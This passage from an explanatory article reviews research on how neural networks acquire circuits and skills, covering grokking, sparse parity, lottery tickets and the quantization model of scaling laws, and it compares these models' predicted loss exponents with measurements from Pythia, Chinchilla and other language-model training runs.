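- **Restricted loss** is the loss when the logits keep only the five frequencies and a constant. It falls as the circuit becomes able to do the task by itself.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when the logits lose those five frequencies. It rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit for pairs it had memorised.

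Both measures changed steadily over thousands of epochs in which performance on new pairs stood still. They divide training into three stages:

| Stage | Epochs | Ordinary loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

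The sudden improvement therefore came after the circuit had formed, while training was removing the network's memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The circuit can do the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours the circuit.

Grokking also depends on a shortage of data. When the researchers trained on at least 60 per cent of the pairs, the network generalised straight away. Language models train on far more varied text and seldom repeat it hundreds of times, so we shouldn't expect most of their circuits to need a cleanup stage. Phase changes don't require a shortage of data, though. In the task with repeated random tokens, the sharp fall occurred even when every training example was new.

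Both measures use the frequencies of the finished circuit, so nobody could have used them to predict the jump. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when a phase change will happen. Researchers may also miss a circuit if they describe it in the wrong terms, as happened with modular multiplication. In earlier work, networks trained on this task seemed to use all the frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that the networks turn multiplication into addition, and that they looked messy because they were analysed as if they were adding the original numbers.

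The trick works like a table of logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so a network can multiply 2 and 6 by adding their exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. When the paper's analysis uses these exponents, only a few frequencies remain, and the neurons fall into clear groups.

### Hidden progress on sparse parity

A long plateau might also mean that the network is searching at random and has not yet found the solution. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested this on sparse parity, a task in which the answer is 0 if a few secret positions in a string of bits contain an even number of ones, and 1 if they contain an odd number. If the secret positions are the first and the fourth, the answer for 1 0 1 1 0 is 0, and the answer for 1 0 1 0 0 is 1.

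The network gets only the strings and their answers, and has to learn which positions matter. Finding just one of the two positions doesn't help, because the answer is 0 half the time whatever that bit is. One of the main experiments used 50 bits and three secret positions, which makes 19,600 possible combinations.

Barak and colleagues found that nearly all the types of network they tried did no better than guessing for a long time and then improved rapidly. They also proved that when there are at least three secret positions and the strings are long, an idealised network has an error rate of at least 49 per cent for almost all of its training time.

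In a million trials, no network succeeded near the start, as some would have if they were searching at random. Barak and colleagues found a better explanation in the gradients. They showed that, for a single neuron that starts with the same weight on every bit, the average gradient can be larger at the secret positions than elsewhere. In the example with five bits and two secret positions, it is three times as large. A typical gap is too small to improve the answers at first, but training amplifies it over many steps. The researchers also tracked how far the weights had moved from their starting values and saw steady change throughout the plateau.

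So the network made progress from the beginning, even though neither its loss nor its accuracy showed it. (A version with many parity tasks at once is the main test bed for the theory of scaling in the next section.)

### Quiet features

Movement in the weights does not show that a network has learned any particular step of a computation. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such steps directly. They trained transformers on ten tasks, including adding binary numbers and searching a set of connected points. On six of the tasks, the loss hardly improved over a wide range of training compute and then fell rapidly. This rapid fall was not grokking, because no training run repeated any examples.

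Adding binary numbers requires keeping track of carries. Naidu and colleagues trained linear probes, simple statistical models that estimate a quantity from a network's activations, to detect the carry at each position. The probes could detect carries at the early positions before the loss fell. The researchers call these quiet features because the network represents them before they visibly improve its answers. They argue that getting a few carries right doesn't prevent mistakes in the rest of the sum, so the loss stays high until the network gets most of the steps right.

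A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use, so they also removed the carry from the activations of a model that had mastered 16-bit addition. The model's loss rose from less than a billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. Another quiet feature, the next digit of the first number, didn't matter for 16-bit sums, but removing it made a 32-bit addition model much worse.

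These removals show that the finished models use some of the quiet features, but not that each feature stayed the same after the plateau. Many quiet features became harder to detect again in models trained with more compute. Naidu and colleagues suggest that these models may have found other ways to represent the same information. If so, some of the early progress was on parts that the final circuit replaced.

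### Is a circuit either learned or not?

A network's behaviour can change abruptly even though the circuit that produces it forms gradually. In modular addition, the circuit took 8,000 epochs to form, more than half the time until the network fully mastered the task. Halfway through those 8,000 epochs, the network already relied partly on the circuit. The excluded loss would have shown this, but a test on new pairs would have suggested that the network had learned nothing useful.

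So a circuit can be partly present in a network's weights. At any point in training, a large network may contain many partly formed circuits, and some may still be incomplete when training stops. When two models both fail at a task, one may be much closer to learning it than the other.

The assumption that circuits form suddenly holds up better as a claim about how much they lower the loss. A half-formed circuit often lowers it very little, while a complete one lowers it by nearly the full amount. If the transition takes up a small part of training, a theory of scaling can reasonably treat it as a single step when adding up the benefits of circuits, even though the circuits themselves probably don't form in one step.

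### Lottery tickets

In the model with u and v, neither strength changes if both start at exactly zero, so the parts need some initial strength. It may come from the network's random initial weights, which could contain rough versions of many circuits by chance. Training would then strengthen the useful ones.

Nanda and colleagues find this the most convincing of three explanations they consider. A head that attends equally to all earlier tokens passes on a little information about the previous token, which may be enough to make an induction head slightly useful. The second explanation is that circuits evolve as eyes did, with each part useful by itself before the next one develops, but this can't fully explain the results on the task with repeated random tokens. The third is that the network changes at random until a half-formed circuit appears. The steady progress in modular addition makes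 this unlikely to be the only cause, though they suspect that all three play some role.

The idea of useful sub-networks in the initial weights is usually traced to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, stated more narrowly. They claimed that a randomly initialised, dense network contains a subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy when trained alone, from the same initial weights, for at most as many steps. More formally, let θ₀ be the initial weights and m a mask of ones and zeros that keeps some weights and removes the others. Suppose the full network reaches its lowest validation loss at step j with test accuracy a, and the subnetwork, trained from m ⊙ θ₀, does so at step j′ with accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that some mask gives

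j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a, with far fewer ones in m than there are weights in the network.

To find such a subnetwork, they trained the full network, removed the smallest weights, reset the rest to their initial values, and repeated the process. In a network with 266,000 weights that recognised handwritten digits, a subnetwork with 21 per cent of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38 per cent sooner than the full network. When they gave the same connections new random initial weights, the subnetwork took 2.5 times as long to learn and was half a percentage point less accurate. So its success depended on its initial weights as well as its connections.

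This experiment shows that the subnetwork was trainable. It does not show that the subnetwork could already do the task, or that ordinary training of the full network works by strengthening that subnetwork. Frankle and Carbin offered this last idea separately, as an "untested conjecture". They added that large networks may be easier to train because they contain more subnetworks that could succeed.

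In 2020 and 2021, people discussed a bolder view on the Alignment Forum, a website about AI safety research. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Does the lottery ticket hypothesis suggest the scaling hypothesis?*, described a random network as containing a sub-network that is already decent at the task, which training reinforces while it suppresses the others. If that were right, a larger network might do better because it contains more candidate sub-networks. Kokotajlo later added a note saying that this reading of the lottery ticket hypothesis at least went beyond the evidence.

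Abram Demski replied that the benefit of scale would depend on how ticket quality is distributed. If the network ends up using its best ticket, and quality follows a normal distribution, the best of a thousand independent tickets is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million only about 4.9. If exceptional tickets are more common, so that the chance of exceeding a quality q falls as 1/q², the best of a million is typically about 32 times as good as the best of a thousand. Nobody knows which distribution is more accurate, and real subnetworks overlap, so they are not independent draws. A network may also combine many tickets, as Liu and Tegmark assumed when they attributed the gains from width to averaging.

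The results on sparse parity give the lottery picture mixed support. How long a network took to learn depended mostly on its initial weights and hardly on the examples it saw, which fits the lottery picture. But wider networks learned faster only up to a point. If success depended on drawing one good ticket, extra width should have kept helping.

The claim that useful subnetworks exist from the start is harder to defend for larger networks. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) reports that pruned subnetworks reach full accuracy only if their training is stable, meaning that two runs from the same weights, with the data in different orders, end in solutions connected by a straight line along which the error stays low. Small networks for recognising digits were stable from initialisation. Larger ones trained on ImageNet photographs became stable only after some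 training, so researchers had to reset the weights that survived pruning to their values from early in training instead of their initial values. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) had also found subnetworks much more stable when reset to a point slightly after initialisation.

Early training in large networks therefore seems to help build the tickets. Pruning may help too, because removing weights changes what a network computes. For example, if two connections with weights of 1 and −1 carry the same signal to a neuron, they cancel out. Removing the second lets the signal through, which the original network didn't do. It is still plausible that random weights give circuits a rough start, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that large networks begin with working circuits and only need to select them.

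### Many small phase changes

The induction bump is unusual because it shows up in the overall loss. Neel Nanda conjectured in 2022 that phase changes are common, and that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small phase changes at different times.

Nanda and colleagues saw this on a small scale when they trained a transformer to add five-digit numbers. The sum has up to six digits, and the network learned to predict each of the six output tokens in a separate phase change. Most of these changes made a small bump in the loss averaged over the six tokens, but one, at around step 270, was not visible because it overlapped with the end of an earlier one. A language model learns from many thousands of different patterns, so averaging could hide nearly all of its phase changes.

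A smooth loss curve could be the sum of many small, sudden drops, but it could equally be the sum of many smooth improvements. Telling these apart requires examining the loss on individual tokens or skills. The conjecture that the curve is made of sudden drops also doesn't explain why loss should follow a power law, because many small drops can add up to a curve of almost any shape, depending on their sizes and timing.

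## How can all-or-nothing circuits add up to a smooth scaling law?

A theory that explains the loss curve as a sum of small drops must specify the size and timing of each drop. In the quantization model, Michaud and colleagues derive both from how often a skill is useful. The more often a skill is useful, the earlier networks learn it and the more it lowers the average loss.

The basic unit, the quantum, might retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or supply some other basic skill. The name refers to Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. The model rests on three hypotheses:

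1. Many prediction problems consist of a countable set of quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and its performance depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so they have a natural order. Well-trained networks learn them in that order, and scale takes a network further down the list.
3. The frequencies with which quanta help prediction follow a power law.

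Under the second hypothesis, a large network would have every quantum of a smaller one plus some rarer ones, so the hypothesis includes both universality and the claim that scale mainly adds parts. The third hypothesis is about the data rather than networks.

### From use frequencies to a power law

Number the quanta from the most to the least useful. By the third hypothesis, the use frequency of quantum k is

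p(k) = k^−(α+1) / Z

where α is a positive number and Z is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. If α is 1, for example, the second quantum helps a quarter as often as the first, and the third a ninth as often.

Making the frequencies add up to 1 builds in an assumption, which is that each example depends on exactly one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such examples monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene. They also assume that every quantum makes the same difference where it applies, lowering the loss on those examples from b to a. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has the average loss

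L(n) = a × [p(1) + … + p(n)] + b × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

Because the frequencies add up to 1, this is the same as

L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

An integral gives a good approximation to the sum in the brackets:

p(n+1) + p(n+2) + … ≈ (1/Z) × ∫ k^−(α+1) dk, from n to infinity, = n^−α / (αZ)

The constant a is the loss that would remain if the network learned every quantum. The rest is the reducible loss, which falls as n^−α.

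The curve looks smooth because each step is tiny compared with the loss that remains. Once a network has learned n quanta, learning one more removes about α/n of the remaining reducible loss. If α is 0.08 and the network has learned a thousand quanta, the next one removes 0.008 per cent. Together, though, the rare quanta account for much of the loss. At this α, about 55 per cent of the original reducible loss remains after the first thousand quanta, and 32 per cent after the first million.

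The loss curve stays close to a power law even in a variant where quanta don't all make the same difference. In this variant, the loss on an example whose quantum is missing is −log p(k), so a rare quantum makes a bigger difference where it applies than a common one. This adds a term proportional to n^−α × log n to the loss.

### From quanta to parameters and data

To derive a scaling law, Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C, and that only the number of parameters limits how many quanta a network can learn. A network with N parameters then learns about N/C quanta, so its reducible loss falls as N^−α.

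For data, they assume that a network learns a quantum only if the training set contains at least τ examples that use it. A set of D examples contains about D × p(k) that use quantum k. The last quantum the network learns is therefore the one for which

D × p(n) = τ, which gives n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1))

and the reducible loss falls as D^−(α/(α+1)). This exponent is smaller than α because each further quantum is rarer than the one before. Doubling the number of quanta takes twice the parameters but 2^(α+1) times the data.

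That argument applies when a network goes through a fixed training set several times. If it never sees an example twice, the limit may be training time instead. Suppose the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p(k), because the gradient for a rare skill is weaker. The loss then falls as a power law in the number of steps, with the same exponent, α/(α+1).

If α = 0.08, close to the parameter exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured in the Pythia models, a network has to learn about 5,800 times as many quanta (2^(1/0.08) = 2^12.5) to halve its reducible loss. This takes about 5,800 times the parameters and about 11,600 times the data (2^(1.08/0.08) = 2^13.5). These figures are very sensitive to the exponent. With 0.34, the parameter exponent in the Chinchilla formula, halving the reducible loss would take less than eight times the parameters.

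Larger networks learn more from the same data, so extra parameters can make up for having less data. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this, but in their model a network learns only as many quanta as the more limiting of the two resources allows, and adding more of the other does nothing. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) replaces this hard limit with a smooth formula in which the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique data is available. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lets quanta differ in the number of parameters and the minimum number of examples they require, and uses this version to argue that an architecture able to express more kinds of computation can scale better.

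### Hutter's earlier model

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had already derived the same exponent for data from a simpler model. The learner keeps a table of every labelled item it has come across. It answers correctly if the next item is in the table and makes an error otherwise. If item i has frequency θ(i), the expected error after D examples is

E(D) = Σ θ(i) × (1 − θ(i))^D

Each term is the probability that item i comes next and was absent from the first D examples. Most of the error comes from items with frequencies near 1/D, because much more common items are almost certainly in the table already and much rarer ones hardly ever come up. When the frequencies fall as i^−(α+1), the error falls as D^−(α/(α+1)).

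Hutter's learner needs only one example of an item, while Michaud and colleagues require τ examples. With a threshold of one, the learning curve depends heavily on which rare items happen to be in the training set, and Hutter showed that one has to average many runs to get a smooth curve. A large τ reduces this noise. Hutter's learner only memorises, and his model covers the amount of data but not the number of parameters. Michaud and colleagues extended the idea to network size and tested it on real networks.

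Hutter's model also shows how much the scaling law depends on the third hypothesis. If the data contain a fixed number of equally common items, the error falls exponentially. If the item frequencies fall exponentially, the error falls as 1/D, a much steeper power law than people observe in deep learning. A small exponent requires a long tail of rare items that together make up a large share of the data.

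### Five hundred parity tasks at once

To test whether networks can behave as the theory predicts, Michaud and colleagues built a data set that fits its assumptions. It combines 500 versions of sparse parity, a task in which a network must find a few secret positions in a string of bits. Each input has 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 is a 1, and its position indicates which subtask to do. The answer is the parity of three of the remaining 100 bits, with a different three for each subtask. With α set to 0.4, the frequency of the kth most common subtask is proportional to k^−1.4, so the most common subtask comes up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

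The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then fell to near zero. The more frequent subtasks generally fell first, and the loss averaged over all subtasks declined smoothly. Varying the number of neurons or training examples gave similar results, with a rough threshold for each subtask below which networks failed to learn it. The results for network size were noisier, perhaps because the initial weights influence which subtasks a network learns.

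The exponents matched the theory less well than the curves did. For training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29, but the measured one was about 0.45. One reason is that learning time grew as p^−0.81 instead of p^−1, so rare subtasks took less extra time than expected. That alone would raise the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. The small number of subtasks may account for some of the remaining gap, because the loss drops faster than a power law as a network runs out of subtasks to learn.

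Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment with other values of α. The parameter exponent was lower than predicted when α was small and higher when it was large. The data exponent was much higher than predicted when α was small. They think this happened because they recorded each network's loss at its lowest point, before it had learned some of the rarer subtasks. When they included subtasks learned after that point, the number learned grew roughly as D^(1/(α+1)), as predicted.

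So a smooth, approximate power law can come from all-or-nothing learning. Since the researchers chose the subtasks and their frequencies, the experiment can't show whether language has the same structure.

### A version with explicit training dynamics

The quantization model assumes that skills appear abruptly but doesn't derive this from gradient descent. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, supplied a derivation for many parity tasks at once. In their model, the strength of each skill is the product of two parameters, as in the two-part circuit with strengths u and v in the previous section. If r(t) is the strength of skill k at time t, as a share of its full value, then

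r(t) = 1 / [1 + (1/r(0) − 1) × e^(−c × p(k) × t)]

where c is a constant that depends on the learning rate. This is an S-shaped curve, flat at first and then steep. The skill's frequency only changes the speed, so a skill that comes up half as often follows the same curve at half the pace.

Adding up the skills gives the same exponents as before, α for parameters and α/(α+1) for data and training time. Nam and colleagues also derived an exponent for compute, which they define as parameters multiplied by training time. The best use of a given amount of compute is to train a network just long enough to learn all the skills it has room for. The reducible loss then falls with exponent α/(α+2). For α = 0.08, halving that loss takes 2^26 (about 67 million) times as much compute, the product of the two factors in the earlier example.

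The model has the skills built in, whereas a real network has to learn which bits matter. Nam and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a constant to a network learning a single skill. The corrected model then predicted when each skill would appear in a network learning five skills. They got similar results when they varied the amount of data or the width of the network. This is good evidence for the mechanism in a small case, although each input involved only one skill, so the skills could not interfere with each other in the model.

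### Learning one skill after another

The prediction for training time assumes that rare skills progress slowly from the start, independently of common ones. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which this fails. A network was trained on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. If the tasks were learned independently, the rarer one should have taken ten times as long, but it took only about twice as long. Its rapid progress began just as the network finished learning the common task.

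They trace this to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so the contributions of two tasks add up. Sign descent changes every parameter by the same amount, and the gradient determines only whether the parameter goes up or down. Until the network has learned the common task, that task's larger gradient determines nearly all the directions, so the network hardly learns the rare task. Once it has learned the common task, that task's gradient vanishes and the rare task's gradient determines the directions. The network then learns the rare task at full speed, however small its gradient is.

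Adam, a widely used optimizer, falls between the two. Michaud and colleagues used Adam in their parity experiment, which may explain why rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than they expected.

The domino model describes the extreme case, in which the network learns skills strictly in sequence and each one takes the same time. It makes the same prediction as the quantization model for parameters but a different one for training steps:

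| | Quantization model | Domino model |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the network has learned n skills | Proportional to n^(α+1) | Proportional to n |
| Exponent for parameters | α | α |
| Exponent for training steps | α/(α+1) | α |
| Increase in steps needed to halve the reducible loss, if α = 0.08 | 11,600 times | 5,800 times |

When Liu and colleagues varied Adam's settings while training networks on the 500 parity tasks, the exponents changed. With the settings that worked best, the exponents tended to lie between the two predictions. (The exponent of 0.45 in the original experiment is slightly above even the domino model's 0.4.) So the exponent for training steps depends on the optimizer as well as the data, and one can't infer skill frequencies from it without accounting for the optimizer. Liu and colleagues think the domino model's equal exponents are closer to published results for language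 models, but they don't claim that the model fully describes scaling.

They also simulated a network with fewer parameters than skills to learn. Each skill was a direction in the space of parameters, so the directions had to overlap, much as features do in superposition. Performance on some skills rose and fell, and on a few it ended up worse than random guessing because they conflicted with stronger skills. So the network did not simply learn the most common skills and leave out the rest.

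The overlap also changed the scaling law. For frequencies proportional to 1/k (α = 0), the quantization model predicts an exponent of zero for parameters, but the simulated loss fell with an exponent of about 0.34.

### Skills that depend on other skills

In all these models, no skill uses the result of another, and skills compete at most for room or for updates. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization model for leaving out how skills build on each other, and Michaud and colleagues themselves say that a hierarchy of dependent quanta might make more sense. The induction circuit, for example, needs a previous-token head. When some skills depend on others, frequency alone can't determine the order in which a network learns them.

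Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add a second factor. Let I be the set of quanta a network has learned so far. They estimate that the time needed to learn a further quantum q is

T(q, I) ∝ κ(q, I) / p(q)

Here p(q), the demand for q, is the share of examples that require it. The conditional complexity κ(q, I) measures how hard q is to learn for a network that already has the quanta in I. It equals the progress still needed divided by how effectively the gradients on the relevant examples produce that progress.

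Suppose a network has to compute x⁸. Learning this directly is hard, but a network that can already square a number only has to square three times in a row. Learning to square lowers the conditional complexity of x⁸ without changing the demand for x⁸.

The network can learn only those quanta whose prerequisites it already has. Among these, it next learns the one with the highest ratio of demand to conditional complexity. For example, it learns a quantum needed on 2 per cent of examples before one needed on 10 per cent if the second is more than five times as hard to learn. If no quantum has prerequisites and all are equally complex, this rule gives the same order as the quantization model.

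### A hierarchy of parity tasks

To test the idea, Minniti and colleagues arranged parity tasks in trees. Each task has its own secret positions in a string of bits. For a task at the top of a tree, the answer is the parity of the bits at those positions. For any other task, the answer is 0 if both that parity and the answer to the task directly above are 1, and 1 otherwise (an operation called NAND). The network receives the bits, a label for the task and the right answer, but no information about the tree.

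They first removed the hierarchy and trained a network on 64 separate tasks. The loss on each task fell sharply, but the average loss took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical task. The network usually learned more frequent tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In four more runs with different random choices, the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.77, so other factors also affected the order.

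In a second experiment, each of 32 tasks combined one part of its own with another part that it shared with several other tasks. The theory predicts that the loss on each task will fall in stages, because computing one part is enough to answer some of the questions. If that part is 0, the answer must be 1. If it is 1, the answer depends on the other part, and the network can only guess between two equally likely answers, which gives a loss of one bit. With only one part learned, the loss should therefore average half a bit. On the task the researchers examined most closely, the network learned the task's own part by training step 750. Its loss stayed near half a bit for roughly 10,000 steps and then dropped towards zero. Loss on a single task can therefore fall in several stages, though the researchers note that this pattern doesn't prove that the network computes the two parts separately.

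A third experiment varied how often the lower tasks in a tree appeared compared with the upper ones. When the two were almost equally frequent, the network learned the upper task first in all 96 pairs. When the lower tasks were five times as frequent, it learned the lower one first in 73 of the 96, apparently by finding a direct way to do it without relying on the upper one. So whether one skill is a prerequisite for another can depend on the training data as well as on the tasks. A quantum in one network may have no counterpart in another network trained on a different mixture.

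In a hierarchy of 60 tasks, learning time was nearly inversely proportional to frequency, which alone still explained 91 per cent of the variance. Adding a task's depth in the hierarchy raised this to 93 per cent, and each level multiplied learning time by about 1.14. For these tasks, taking account of the hierarchy improves only slightly on the original model.

### A power law from the shape of the hierarchy

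Michaud and colleagues assume that use frequencies follow a power law. Minniti and colleagues try to derive it from how skills build on each other. General skills, such as recognising a noun phrase, are near the top of the hierarchy, and many other skills require them. The lower levels contain many more skills, such as finding a particular kind of bug in a program, but each is seldom useful.

Suppose each level has twice as many quanta as the one above, and the demand for each quantum falls by a factor of 2.3 from one level to the next. At depth d, a quantum's rank is then around 2^d and its demand is proportional to 2.3^−d. Since 2.3 is about 2^1.2, the demand at rank k is proportional to k^−1.2, which is a power law with α = 0.2. In general, if W(d) is the number of quanta down to depth d and p(d) is the typical demand there, the condition is

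log p(d) = −(1 + α) × log W(d) + a roughly constant term

Neither quantity has to follow a power law, and in the example both change exponentially with depth. The condition nearly restates the third hypothesis, because W(d) is roughly the rank of a quantum at depth d. It suggests why use frequencies might follow a power law, but someone would still have to show that skills in language multiply and become rarer at the right relative rates.

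The derivation also allows rarer quanta to take up more parameters. If the size of quantum k in parameters grows as k^δ, the parameter exponent becomes α/(1 + δ). An exponent of 0.08 could therefore mean that α is 0.08 and all quanta are the same size, or that α is 0.16 and size grows in proportion to k.

Minniti and colleagues tested the predictions on trees where they set the demand at each level. To measure scaling with parameters, they trained networks of ten widths on 504 tasks. For scaling with data, they followed one wide network through training for each value of α, on 4,088 tasks. The last two columns of the table give the data exponents fitted separately to the first and second halves of the same stretch of training.

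| α, which is also the predicted parameter exponent | Measured parameter exponent | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent | First half only | Second half only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.203 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | 0.259 | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.284 | 0.153 |
| 0.34 | 0.320 | 0.253 | 0.288 | 0.434 | 0.116 |

The parameter exponents are close to the predictions, but the researchers used only one random seed. For the largest α, they also had to choose among saved versions of the networks because some became unstable late in training. The data exponents are much less convincing. If the loss followed a power law, both halves of the loss curve would have about the same exponent, but the second half's exponent is always much lower.

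Even the better result is weak evidence about whether the networks reused earlier skills, because a network that learned every task separately, in order of frequency, could produce a similar curve. Minniti and colleagues acknowledge that a scaling curve alone can't establish their mechanism. A hierarchy also doesn't always produce a power law. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes one kind of data with a hidden hierarchy of rules for which the learning curve has a single S shape.

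### Looking for quanta in a small transformer

Parity tasks come with a known list of skills. Minniti and colleagues tested whether they could recover quanta without such a list by training a three-layer transformer to turn numerals into English, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". It learned from only 300 numbers of up to six digits.

For each word the transformer had to predict, they estimated how much each stretch of training had helped, layer by layer. They then looked for groups of predictions that had improved at the same times. A prediction was either in a group or not, matching the idea that an example either requires a quantum or doesn't. This gave 13 groups, which they treated as candidate quanta.

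On new predictions, the groups accounted for 45 to 53 per cent of the variation in how much training had helped. A method with the same number of components but no in-or-out rule accounted for 75 to 79 per cent. Some of what the transformer learned evidently didn't fit into 13 all-or-nothing units.

The researchers next built a second network out of the 13 candidates, each of which could switch on or off, and trained it to imitate the transformer's layers. It had 36 per cent as many parameters and predicted the same next word as the transformer 84.7 per cent of the time. Small disagreements add up over a number's full name, and the second network got only 45.7 per cent of complete names right, compared with the transformer's 70.3 per cent.

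Many of the imitation's parts had a recognisable role. For example, some were active just after the word "hundred", and others when there were still tens or units to name. In a more detailed version with 22 groups, the groups that the transformer learned later tended to matter for fewer predictions and to involve changes to more of its neurons, as the theory predicts. The researchers describe this result as a consistency check, because all 22 groups come from a single training run and the number of neurons is a rough stand-in for conditional complexity.

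The analysis found no clear unit for handling zeros inside a number, as in 3002, and the transformer made its largest errors on such numbers. Minniti and colleagues therefore tried using the theory to improve training. They wrote a program for naming numbers as a set of 20 quanta and trained a network to follow it. They then trained a larger transformer to match that network's internal signals and give the right words. Its accuracy on complete names rose from 84.9 to 94.7 per cent, and on those with internal zeros from 61.7 to 89.0 per cent.

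The improvement shows that a transformer can benefit from being taught suitable quanta, but not that it would find the same ones unaided. The researchers have not yet reported results from scrambling the signals, which would show whether the gain depends on the program's structure. They also have not tried the method on ordinary text, for which nobody can list the right quanta in advance.

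## Do language models scale the way this account says?

Michaud and colleagues tested whether ordinary text has the structure they had built into their parity tasks. They measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of held-out text. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back.

For the six smaller models, the average loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model didn't fit the curve well, so the researchers left it out of the measurement. The power law alone is weak support for quanta, because several theories without quanta also predict one. Researchers can test the account better by examining single tokens, how the exponents for parameters and data are related, and whether tokens improve in groups.

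### Loss on single tokens

The simplest version of the theory assumes that each token depends on one quantum. If so, a histogram of token losses should have two peaks, and some tokens should move from the high-loss peak to the low-loss one as models get larger.

The Pythia models showed no such split. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but the other losses did not cluster around a second value. Those low-loss tokens contributed very little to the average loss. Most of it came from tokens with a loss of roughly 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the right token a probability between about 1/32 and 1/1,000.

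The missing peak counts against steps of equal size, but not against steps in general. Quanta could differ in how much they help, which would spread out the losses of tokens whose quantum the model hasn't learned. Some tokens are also unpredictable for any model, such as the name of a character who has just entered a story.

Michaud and colleagues also tracked the loss on individual tokens across the seven models. On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as it should if those tokens are monogenic. On most, it fell at several sizes. If the theory is right, these tokens are polygenic, meaning that they depend on many quanta. For example, predicting a word in a chemistry textbook might require some grammar, a fact about acids and a sense of the book's style. If models acquired these at three different sizes, the loss on that word would fall in three steps.

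Polygenic tokens need not spoil the derivation of the power law. Suppose quantum k lowers the loss by the same amount, Δ, on every token that uses it, and that the benefits of different quanta add up. A network with the first n quanta then has the reducible loss

Δ × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

just as before, except that the use frequencies may now add up to more than 1. The derivation does fail if the benefits don't add up, for instance if either of two quanta is enough to predict a token, or if one is useless without the other.

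This makes the theory very hard to refute, because with enough quanta it can reproduce any falling curve. Michaud worried in the January 2026 essay that the polygenic reading adds epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers used to make their model of the planets fit what they saw. The original paper had already said that the theory's riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and conceded that a smooth process might explain scaling more simply.

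Even the sharp drops are uncertain evidence. Each model size had only one training run, so some of the drops may be noise. Michaud and colleagues suggest training several models of each size, starting from different random weights, to see whether the average over runs falls smoothly. Neighbouring models also differ in size by a factor of about 2.6 on average, so a smooth but fairly steep improvement could look like a step.

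Researchers could test the polygenic reading by looking for steps that tokens share. If a quantum is real and thousands of tokens use it, a network's predictions of all those tokens should improve when it learns the quantum. Disabling the part of the network responsible should then undo that improvement and affect few other tokens.

### Do the exponents agree?

The quantization model predicts that if the exponent for parameters is α, the exponent for data is α/(α+1), which is always smaller. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured 0.076 for parameters, so the model predicts about 0.071 for data. They measured 0.095 for data, which is larger than the parameter exponent and so contradicts the model's prediction.

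Other measurements don't consistently match the prediction either. The original Chinchilla fit comes fairly close, but Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the results in 2024 and got a data exponent well above the prediction. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* fits the Chinchilla formula to two newer sets of training runs, one of its own and one from Kim and colleagues (2026).

| Measurements | Parameter exponent | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent |
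|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Pythia (training steps) | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037 to 0.06 |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, 2024 refit | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Data-constrained runs | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Runs by Kim and colleagues | 1.16 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The measured exponent is above the prediction in three rows and below it in the other three. The last two rows deserve the least weight, because the Chinchilla formula fits those runs poorly. In the data-constrained runs, leaving out the five runs with the most data lowers the data exponent from 0.29 to 0.19. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from a range of earlier studies and found them too messy to definitively support or contradict their theory, and the newer measurements are also inconclusive.

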